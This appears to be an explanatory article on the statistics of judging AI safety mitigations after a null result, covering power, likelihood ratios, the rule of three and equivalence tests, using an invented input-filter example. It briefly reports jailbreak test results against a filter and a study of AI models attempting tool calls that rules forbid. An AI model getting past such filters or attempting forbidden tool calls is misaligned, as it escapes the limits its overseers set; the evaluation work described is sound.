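# Deciding whether to keep a safety mitigation when its effect cannot be detected

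## The decision and the terms it needs

A safety mitigation is a measure meant to lower the chance or the size of a harm, such as a guard on a machine or a filter in front of an AI model. Engineers usually call it a defence when it has to hold against an adversary, meaning someone actively trying to get past it. Teams sometimes test an existing mitigation and find no statistically significant difference between running it and not running it, which is called a null result. The test does not settle whether to keep the mitigation, so the team must still decide. Doctors and safety regulators have faced this problem for decades, and AI developers now face it too.

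In an invented example, a company runs an AI assistant behind an input filter, a small program that reads each request first and blocks those that look dangerous. To measure the filter's effect, the company's safety team sends the assistant 400 test prompts with the filter off and another 400 with it on. Each set of 400 is called an arm of the test. The assistant produces 8 harmful outputs with the filter off and 6 with it on. The filter costs $200,000 a year in computing and wrongly blocked harmless requests. The assistant receives 1 million risky requests a year, and the company estimates that each harmful output does $100 of damage.

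Real safety filters use extra computing and block some harmless requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs automated checks on every user request to its Fable models, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* acknowledges that these checks flag some harmless requests. According to *Exstill* (2026), one of the company's earlier filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that reduced refusals to 0.05% of traffic, with about a fortieth of the computing overhead of an older design. Wrongly blocked requests can still be the larger drawback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate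 users, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some weeks later it narrowed the filter, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology-related requests ended up with a less capable model.

The earlier of these filters also had an obvious effect. *Exstill* reports that the filter cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model into harmful answers, from 86% to 4.4%. The invented filter's effect is harder to detect because the assistant it protects already refuses nearly everything dangerous, so there is little harm left to remove.

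### What the test measured

The harm rate is the share of trials that end in the harmful outcome. It was 2.0% (8 of 400) with the filter off and 1.5% (6 of 400) with it on. The effect is the harm rate with the mitigation minus the rate without it, here −0.5 percentage points, and the benefit is the size of that fall, 0.5 points. If the true benefit were 0.5 points and the test prompts resembled the risky requests that users send, the filter would prevent 5,000 harmful outputs a year, or $500,000 of damage. That is two and a half times what the filter costs, so the team's decision would be easy.

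But the estimate rests on a difference of two outputs. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth over many repeats of the test, is the square root of (0.02 × 0.98 / 400) + (0.015 × 0.985 / 400), which comes to about 0.93 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.3 points. (With counts this small the formula is approximate, and exact methods shift the ends a little.)

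That range is wide enough to include a fall of 2 percentage points, which is as large as the whole harm rate measured without the filter. The six harmful outputs in the filtered arm show that the filter doesn't stop all harm, but a true harm rate of 3% without it and 1% with it would still fit the counts. The range also includes an increase of a full point in the harm rate. In money, it runs from $2.3 million of damage averted each year to $1.3 million of damage added.

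Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the "95%" describes the method over many uses. If the assumptions behind the intervals hold, about 95% of them will contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. It is safer to read the interval as the set of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

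Most teams would also run a significance test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the filter's effect on the harm rate is exactly zero. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. By convention, a result is significant when P is 0.05 or less. Teams should set this cut-off when they design the test and not change it once the data are in. For the filter, P is about 0.6, so a filter that did nothing would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than half the time.

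It would be a mistake to conclude from a non-significant result that the filter does nothing. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, notes that around half of scientific papers contain this mistake about their own non-significant results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training still misread significance tests. A P value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a high one cannot establish that it is. Greenland and colleagues point out that zero is only one of many effect sizes that such a test fails to reject. The effect most compatible with the filter's data is the observed fall of 0.5 points. A fall of one point fits the data about as well as no effect, since both are 0.5 points away from the observed fall.

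### Power and prior

A test's power is the probability, calculated beforehand, that it will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. The lower the power, the less surprising a null result should be. If the filter halves the harm rate from 2% to 1%, a test with 400 prompts per arm has a power of about 21%, so it would give a null result roughly four times out of five. Raising the power to the usual 80% would require about 2,300 prompts per arm. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% with the same power would require nearly 11,000 per arm.

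Existing AI safety tests are often no larger. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate. HarmBench, a widely cited suite of 400 prompts, had 18.7% power, and none of the eight reached 80%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per arm in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction.

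All these figures depend on the prompts being independent, which the running example stipulates. Real suites often contain families of prompts written from one template, and a model that fails on one prompt in a family is more likely to fail on the others. Kaur shows that even a small correlation within families substantially reduces a suite's effective size. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each, the effective size is the number of prompts divided by 1.9, so 400 prompts would carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

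Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) published such a null result in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six AI models access to tools, such as database queries, and tested whether rules that block forbidden tool calls also deter the models from attempting them. No model's rate of attempts changed significantly, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. But with about 252 trials per group, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of at least 10 to 13 points. They therefore concluded only that a deterrent effect was undetectable at this sample size, and left open that a smaller one exists. According to *Phantom Gains* (2026), a paper on auditing AI self-improvement, a null result is uninformative unless its power is known, and their reporting meets that standard.

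*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial by less careful investigators, who compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients although their own calculation had called for 1,800. Even if the difference they cared about was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

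Power is a property of a test's design, fixed before anyone sees the data. Greenland and colleagues warn against using it to interpret an observed result, and the confidence interval is better for that purpose. If a test with 90% power detects no effect, it does not follow that there is a 10% chance the effect is real.

To get such a probability, the team needs a prior, which is the probability it gave a hypothesis before it knew the test result. An engineer who has seen similar filters work on other products might have given 70% to the hypothesis that this one halves the harm rate. A colleague who has spent years getting past such filters might have given it 20%. Neither number comes from the 800 prompts, so the two can agree on every count in the test and still disagree about how likely the filter is to halve the harm rate.

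### Two mistakes and three policies

The team can go wrong by keeping a useless mitigation or by dropping a useful one. If the filter does nothing, keeping it wastes $200,000 a year. If it halves the harm rate from 2% to 1%, dropping it saves that $200,000 but lets through 10,000 more harmful outputs a year, which cause $1 million of damage, for a net loss of $800,000. The company can see the wasted money in its budget, but it may never trace the extra damage, which is spread over a million requests, to the missing filter.

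Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five of the trials found a significant effect. Pooled together, the 24 showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but by then the non-significant results had long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

The corresponding errors in a statistical test are called Type I and Type II. A Type I error is declaring an effect that does not exist, and the 0.05 cut-off holds its probability to 5% when the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error is missing an effect that does exist. In the filter test, its probability is about 79% if the filter halves the harm rate. A team that removed the filter whenever a test came out non-significant would be accepting these probabilities, even though nobody chose them by comparing $200,000 with $800,000.

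A team could adopt one of three policies instead of defaulting to the cut-off. It can keep the mitigation if it had good reason to expect a benefit before the test and the test has not overturned that reason. It can require whoever wants to keep a mitigation to prove its benefit, and remove the mitigation if they can't. Or it can weigh the mitigation's known drawbacks against its best estimate of the unmeasured benefit, taking into account how uncertain that estimate is.

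### Undetected, undetectable and negligible

People use "we found no effect" to describe three different situations, and the choice of policy matters more in some than in others.

The filter's effect is so far undetected, but the test was small. The team could run one several times larger and have a much better answer within weeks. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* calls such data insensitive, meaning that they cannot distinguish a theory that predicts an effect from the hypothesis of no effect.

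Some effects cannot be detected by any feasible test. Rarer harms take more prompts to measure, and Kaur's figure of 4,670 prompts per arm at a harm rate of 1% rises to roughly 4.7 million at a rate of one in 100,000. Kaur also calculates a limit for the simplest kind of evaluation, which sends prompts to one model and counts the harmful outputs. Suppose the evaluation has to distinguish between a given harm rate and half that rate, with a budget of 100,000 prompts. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that finds no harmful outputs cannot halve the odds in favour of the higher rate. A mitigation against a harm that rare could be very valuable, and counting harmful outputs would not reveal it.

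Data can also show that an effect is negligible, if the whole interval lies within a margin that the team set before seeing the data. The margin is the smallest effect that would matter to the decision. An interval from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 0.1 points would be strong evidence against keeping the input filter, because even the fall would avert only $100,000 of damage a year, half of what the filter costs. The interval from the 800 prompts is 18 times as wide, so it doesn't show that the filter's effect is negligible.

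## How much a null result should change belief

Before the test, the engineer thought there was a 70% chance that the input filter halves the harm rate. Bayes' rule determines how far the null result should lower that probability. The rule is easiest to apply with odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 lowers them to nearly 0.

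The design of the test fixes both probabilities for a null result. If the filter halves the harm rate from 2% to 1%, the test misses the effect with a probability of 1 − power, which is 0.79. If the filter does nothing, the test finds no significant difference with a probability of 1 − significance level, which is 0.95. So the likelihood ratio is

(1 − power) / (1 − significance level) = 0.79 / 0.95 ≈ 0.83.

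Suppose the engineer gives the other 30% to the hypothesis that the filter does nothing. The odds before the test were 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by 0.83 gives 1.94, a probability of about 66%. The same calculation takes the colleague from 20% to about 17%. The test therefore narrows the gap between them from 50 points to about 49.

A larger test would have moved both of them further. The table applies the same formula to tests of several sizes, each looking for a fall from 2% to 1% and finding no significant difference.

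| Prompts per arm | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | A 70% belief becomes | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21% | 0.83 | 66% | 17% |
| 1,130 | 50% | 0.53 | 55% | 12% |
| 2,300 | 80% | 0.21 | 33% | 5% |
| 3,800 | 95% | 0.05 | 11% | 1% |

Even after a null result from a test with the usual 80% power, the engineer would still believe there is a one in three chance that the filter halves the harm rate. Several smaller independent tests can provide as much evidence as one large test, because their likelihood ratios multiply.

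The ratio also depends on the size of the effect. If the filter cuts harm by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, the test has only about 8% power and a null result has a ratio of 0.96, so it is almost worthless as evidence. The test reaches about 81% power only if the filter removes all the harm, and the six harmful outputs in the filtered arm already show that this filter doesn't.

### Absence of evidence

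Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", has become a slogan, and it is good advice for most of the trials they had in mind. They cite a review of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978–79, all with P values above 0.1. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better. Altman and Bland wanted doctors to stop calling such trials "negative".

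As a general rule of inference, though, the slogan is false. If a significant result would have raised the engineer's belief in the filter, a null result must lower it. In the formula, the ratio is below 1 whenever the power exceeds the significance level. The size of the drop depends on how likely the test was to find the effect. With 21% power, the drop is small enough to ignore. With 95% power, a null result is 19 times as probable if the filter does nothing as it is if the filter halves the harm rate, so it is clearly evidence of absence.

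Altman and Bland advise readers who hear that "there is no evidence" to ask first whether anyone has collected data, and then to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval. They also say, correctly, that nobody can prove the absence of a relation, but a team deciding about a filter doesn't need proof. Their warning matters most when the risk is small, as in their 1995 examples of pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible transmission of BSE (mad cow disease) from cows. Confidence intervals for small risks are likely to be wide, so a null result is compatible with a wide range of effects.

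### Using the counts

The ratio of 0.83 is based only on the fact that the difference between the arms was not significant, but the team also has the counts. Both hypotheses predict a harm rate of 2% in the unfiltered arm, so the 8 harmful outputs there favour neither. In the filtered arm, the probability of exactly 6 harmful outputs in 400 is 10.4% if the true rate is 1% and 12.2% if it is 2%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.85, which puts the engineer's belief at about 67% instead of 66%.

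This calculation treats the unfiltered rate of 2% as known. A team that doubts that rate can instead consider only how the 14 harmful outputs divide between the arms. If the filter does nothing, each is equally likely to come from either arm. If the filter halves the harm rate, about one in three should come from the filtered arm. The observed split, 8 unfiltered and 6 filtered, is 0.88 times as probable if the filter halves the rate as if it does nothing, so all three methods give nearly the same answer.

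That agreement is partly luck. Suppose the filtered arm had produced only 2 harmful outputs. The difference would still not have been significant (P about 0.056), but a split of 8 to 2 is 4.4 times as probable if the filter halves the harm rate as if it does nothing, so the engineer's belief should have risen from 70% to about 91%. If the filtered arm had produced 12 harmful outputs, the result would also have been non-significant, but by the same method the engineer's belief should have fallen from 70% to about 15%. A reader told only that there was "no significant difference" could not tell these two results apart. The formula that uses power is right for a team planning a test, or for a reader who knows nothing else about the result, but the counts give a better estimate once they are available.

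### Power calculated after the fact

Teams that get a null result often calculate the power of their test as if the observed effect were the true one. Statisticians call this observed power, and some statistical software reports it automatically. For the filter it is about 8%. This figure adds no information beyond the test result, though a defender of the filter might cite it as proof that the test could not have detected an effect.

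The filter's observed power of 8% adds no information to its P value of 0.6. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that for any given test the P value completely determines the observed power. In a simple one-sided test, a P value of exactly 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and higher P values always correspond to lower power. Calculating power after an experiment was a widespread mistake when they wrote. They list 19 applied journals that had published articles recommending it, and at least two journals asked authors to do it as a matter of policy.

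Observed power can also rank null results in the wrong order. People who use it reason that a null result supports "no effect" more strongly when observed power is high. The 8 to 2 split is plainly better evidence that the filter works than the 8 to 6 split is. But its observed power is about 48%, compared with 8% for the 8 to 6 split, so by this reasoning it would be the better evidence that the filter does nothing. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

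Their objection also affects the formula for the likelihood ratio. The 21% in that formula is the power to detect a halving, an effect size the team chose without looking at the data, so it avoids the circularity of observed power. But Hoenig and Heisey argue that even this kind of power is a poor guide to a result already in hand. They imagine an experiment that produces an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result just misses significance. If the true effect were 4, the test would have had about 97% power, so a reader who knew only that the result was null would count it as evidence of more than 35 to 1 against an effect of 4 compared with no effect. Yet the estimate lies exactly halfway between 0 and 4, so the data favour neither.

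### What published safety tests can detect

Power should be calculated when a test is planned, and AI safety tests tend to have too little. In Kaur's audit of eight suites, the power to detect a halving of a 1% harm rate ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench, one of the two most widely cited suites of adversarial prompts, has 520 prompts and 22.6% power. Even a one-sided test, which needs fewer prompts because it checks only for a reduction, requires 3,679 per arm to reach 80% power, more than any of the eight suites has.

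By the formula above, a null result on XSTest has a likelihood ratio of about 0.90 and would lower a 70% belief that the mitigation halves the harm rate to 68%. On SafetyBench the ratio is 0.43, which would lower the same belief to 50%. These figures depend on assumed harm rates, and the calculation uses nothing about each suite except its number of prompts. Not all the suites measure harmful outputs. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur's audit is therefore a good guide to what suites of these sizes could detect, but not to their quality.

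A null result is even weaker evidence when the prompts are related. Kaur's divisor of 1.9 for families of ten comes from a standard survey sampling formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of 25 and the same correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a suite's effective size is only about 29% of its nominal size. If the 400 prompts in each arm of the filter test came in separate families of ten with the same correlation, the power to detect a halving would fall from 21% to about 13%. The null result would then have a ratio of about 0.91, and the engineer's belief would fall only from 70% to 68%.

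Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a social-science method that uses the results to estimate the dependence between answers in the same family. Each family counts as one observation if its answers always agree, and the ordinary standard error is correct if they are unrelated. Real suites fall somewhere between the two. The same problem affects reading tests that ask several questions about one passage and tests that translate one question into many languages.

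Clustered standard errors are less reliable in small tests because they rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated test results with clustered questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters explicitly contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. A safety team with a few dozen families and a handful of harmful outputs should therefore be wary of the standard formulas.

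Published results often omit the information readers would need to correct them. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card reports only the number of prompts. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the harm rate per response from the published figures. In one of the four cases, the model gave a bad answer in about half of its samples, which suggests that the rate per prompt and the rate per response would differ.

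### When nothing goes wrong

When a test produces no harmful outputs, the usual formula for a confidence interval fails because an observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed this problem in a 1983 paper for doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Under their rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the approximate 95% upper bound on its true rate is 3/n.

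If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the 3/n rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

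For AdvBench, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts supports an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. By the same rule, a team needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output when the true rate is one in 1,000. Kaur calculates that a model with that rate would produce no harmful outputs in 520 prompts 59% of the time.

Kaur also converts clean results into likelihood ratios that compare a given harm rate for a single model with half that rate. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. This is far stronger evidence than the same prompts could provide as a null comparison between two arms, but a team can't count on getting it, since a model with the lower rate would produce a clean run only about 7% of the time. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3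 to 1. Kaur concludes that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether are overcorrecting, because the benchmarks are informative about common harms, even though they provide very little information about rare ones.

Measuring what a mitigation contributes requires comparing results with and without it. If the filtered arm had produced no harmful outputs in 400 prompts, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate with the filter on at about 0.75%. But the assistant might have produced as few harmful outputs without the filter.

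The bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, but few people would have expected the new agent to be that dangerous. Winkler et al. started from a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, their estimate was 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%.

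People use upper bounds to be cautious, but treating a bound as the actual rate can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and treating that bound as the actual rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues used a prior based on expert advice and calculated 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure had made the disorder look less likely. A safety team that saw no harm in the filtered arm could make the same mistake. If it treated the 0.75% bound as the filtered harm rate and compared it with 2% unfiltered, it would credit the filter with a benefit of 1.25 percentage points, when the best estimate from the counts was 2, and it might drop a good filter.

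### A null result that changed experts' minds

A 2025 trial shows how hard it can be to decide what to conclude from a null result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial raises the same statistical problem as a test of a mitigation, although a null result was reassuring for AI assistance and would be a reason to doubt a filter.

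Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut novices' chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They later calculated that, at the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

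On those figures, the trial should have changed few minds, but some forecasters did revise their estimates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They also asked for the probability of a large disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, one of the trial's senior authors called the result very informative, partly because it had surprised most of the experts.

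The trial was strong evidence against the predicted success rate with AI, but weaker evidence about how much AI helps. Four successes among 77 people give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13% for the success rate with AI. Even the top of that range is less than half of the predicted 27%, so the prediction was badly wrong, regardless of how the other group did. The median predictions also implied that AI would multiply novices' success rate by 2.25, in which case about 70% of the successes should have come from the AI group. If AI made no difference, about half should have. Four of the nine successes came from the AI group, a result roughly a third as probable if AI has the predicted effect as if it has none. Someone who gave 70% to a 2.25-fold increase and 30% to no effect should have lowered the 70% to about 43%. That is a much bigger change than the filter test justifies, but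 it doesn't settle whether AI helps.

AI may still have helped the novices. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, and notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

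The people who left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged may have been reasonable too. An outbreak depends on much more than whether novices can complete three laboratory tasks, and the trial tested only models from mid-2025. It may also have understated what those models could do for a skilled user, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The updates are easy to assess because the respondents had written down their predictions beforehand, as the METR post recommends. Before the next test of the filter, the engineer and the sceptical colleague could likewise each record how many harmful outputs they expect in each arm.

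## Showing that a mitigation makes no difference worth having

A team that wants to remove the input filter needs evidence that the filter's effect is too small to matter, which is a stronger result than "no significant difference". An experiment cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can rule out every effect above a stated size. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, treat these as separate claims. They advise anyone who wants to call an effect negligible to decide in advance what size is too small to matter and then run an equivalence test.

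Equivalence tests come from drug research. A company that sells a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original brand. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, then at the US Food and Drug Administration, argued for the version now in wide use. In *Equivalence Tests* (2017), Lakens adapted it for psychologists, who often wrote "no effect" when they had only a non-significant result.

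### How the test works

The team chooses a margin before it sees any data. If the margin is 0.5 percentage points, for example, the team will treat the filter as making no difference worth having if the true effect is a rise or fall of less than 0.5 points.

Next, the team reverses the usual null hypothesis of no effect. An equivalence test assumes that the filter has an effect at least as large as the margin, so a small or noisy experiment leaves that assumption standing. Because the effect could go in either direction, there are two hypotheses to reject: that the filter lowers the harm rate by 0.5 points or more, and that it raises the rate by 0.5 points or more. The team tests each one separately at the 5% level. If d is the observed effect, m the margin and SE the standard error, the two test statistics are

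(d + m) / SE and (m − d) / SE,

and both must exceed 1.645 for the team to declare equivalence.

In the test with 400 prompts per arm, d was −0.5 points and SE was 0.93 points. The first statistic is therefore 0 (P = 0.50) and the second is 1.08 (P = 0.14), so the filter fails both tests. The first statistic is 0 because the observed fall equals the margin, so the data provide no evidence about whether the true fall is larger or smaller than the margin.

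Schuirmann shows that the two tests always give the same result as simply checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its own 5% risk of error. The true effect can lie beyond only one end of the margin, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%. For the filter, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 1.0 point, which extends well beyond the margin at both ends.

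Lakens recommends running the ordinary test as well, which gives four possible results. An effect can be only significantly different from zero, only equivalent to zero, both, or neither. Both are true whenever a large test detects an effect too small to matter. If neither is true, the result is inconclusive, as it is for the filter.

Before equivalence tests became standard, drug researchers used a shortcut that AI teams may also find tempting. They declared two drugs equivalent if an ordinary significance test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference that mattered. Schuirmann objects that a study can fail this test because it is more precise. In his example, two drugs count as equivalent if they differ by less than 20 units, and a small study observes a difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the shortcut declares the drugs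 equivalent. With a standard error of 2 it does not, because the difference of 10 is now significant, even though the more precise study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. The two one-sided tests sensibly declare equivalence only in the more precise study. The shortcut's error rate is also unpredictable. Its maximum risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is 6% in a study of about 12 people, nearly 10% in a somewhat larger one, and approaches 20% as studies grow.

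### How many prompts a removal needs

If the filter truly does nothing, the number of prompts needed in each arm to show equivalence is about

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / m²,

where p is the harm rate in both arms and m is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.645, from the 5% level of each test. For 80% power z₂ is 1.282, because the 20% risk of failure is split between the two tests. With a harm rate of 2% and a margin of 0.5 points, this gives 0.0392 × 8.56 / 0.000025, or about 13,400 prompts per arm.

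A team deciding whether to remove the filter needs fewer prompts, because it only has to show that removal raises the harm rate by less than the margin. It can do this with a one-sided non-inferiority test. It doesn't need to rule out the possibility that the filter makes things worse, since that would be another reason to remove it. With one test instead of two, z₂ falls to 0.842 and the requirement falls to about 9,700 prompts per arm. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives this formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Some researchers use a stricter 2.5% level, as the formula in *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* does, which would raise the requirement to about 12,300.

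The original 400 prompts per arm were far too few. At a harm rate near 2%, a test with fewer than about 4,200 prompts per arm cannot show equivalence within 0.5 points, even if both arms produce the same number of harmful outputs, because the interval extends past the margin. If the prompts come in related families, the team must also multiply its sample by the divisor from the previous section. Families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 would raise the required sample from 9,700 prompts per arm to about 18,400.

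All these figures assume that the filter has no effect. If it actually lowers the harm rate from 2.0% to 1.75%, its benefit is half the margin, so removing it should still pass the test. But distinguishing a loss of 0.25 percentage points from a loss of 0.5 takes about 36,000 prompts per arm. A team that suspects its filter helps a little should plan for this larger sample.

### Choosing the margin

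The margin affects the number of prompts the test needs more than anything else the team controls, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The margin also determines how large an effect counts as not worth having, so a team that wants to remove a mitigation has an incentive to choose a wide margin.

*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters to the people affected, which in medicine means asking clinicians and patients. It should be the same whether a trial is meant to show a benefit or to show that nothing has been lost. For the filter, a natural candidate is the break-even effect of 0.2 points, the smallest benefit that repays the filter's cost. By that standard, the margin of 0.5 points is too generous. A filter that prevented 0.4 points of harm would avert $400,000 of damage a year at a cost of $200,000, yet its effect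 would fall inside the margin. With a margin of 0.2 points, the non-inferiority test needs about 61,000 prompts per arm and the equivalence test about 84,000.

Medical trials rarely need such numbers because their margins are much wider. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that the median margin was 8 percentage points in the 58 trials that used a difference in proportions, and the smallest was 0.5 points. As a share of the control group's event rate, the median margin was about 20%. The filter's margin of 0.5 points equals the smallest in the review, but it is a quarter of the 2% harm rate, so in relative terms it is slightly looser than the median.

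Drug researchers often set the margin in two steps, which *Through the looking glass* calls M1 and M2. M1 is the benefit that the existing drug has reliably shown in earlier trials, taken from the cautious end of a 95% confidence interval. M2 is the part of that benefit that doctors would be willing to lose, a matter of judgement. The filter's team can't set a margin this way, because the 95% interval from the filter's only test includes zero and so doesn't reliably establish any benefit. The team has to base the margin on the consequences of harmful outputs instead.

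Lakens suggests that researchers who cannot say what size of effect matters use the smallest effect they can reliably rule out with the sample they are able to collect. He presents this as a way for psychologists to get started, and it is a poor guide for safety. With 400 prompts per arm and 80% power, the margin would be about 2.9 percentage points. The assistant's harm rate without the filter is only 2%, so even a perfect filter's effect would fall inside that margin.

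Choosing the margin from the results is even worse, because a team can always find one wide enough to contain the interval and so call any result "equivalent". For the filter, any margin above 2.0 points would do. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoid this mistake. They studied what happens when researchers replace an AI model that scores research proposals with a newer version. Among other things, they tested whether giving both versions the same background facts would close the gap between their scores. The facts narrowed it by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out effects of 0.143 or more. Because they took the 0.143 from the data, they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence. They considered another bound, 0.427, too large to support any claim of no effect, so they advise reading that result as inconclusive. The filter's result,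 with its exclusion bound of 2.0 points, should also be read as inconclusive.

### Safety scores that are equivalent only on average

Equivalence tests are still rare in AI safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used them to test whether models score differently on safety benchmarks when they run inside a scaffold, software that organises a model's work into several steps. He compared three scaffolds with direct calls to the model. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. The multi-agent scaffold is close to a mitigation because a second copy of the model reviews each answer for unsafe, biased or false content before the first copy finalises it.

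Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. He analyzed 60,112 scored answers. Before collecting the data, he registered a margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. His results include all four verdicts.

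| Scaffold and benchmark | Change in safety score (points) | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce, bias | −8.3 | −9.2 to −7.5 | Different |
| ReAct, sycophancy | +0.3 | −1.1 to +1.7 | Equivalent |
| ReAct, all four benchmarks | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.3 | Both at once |
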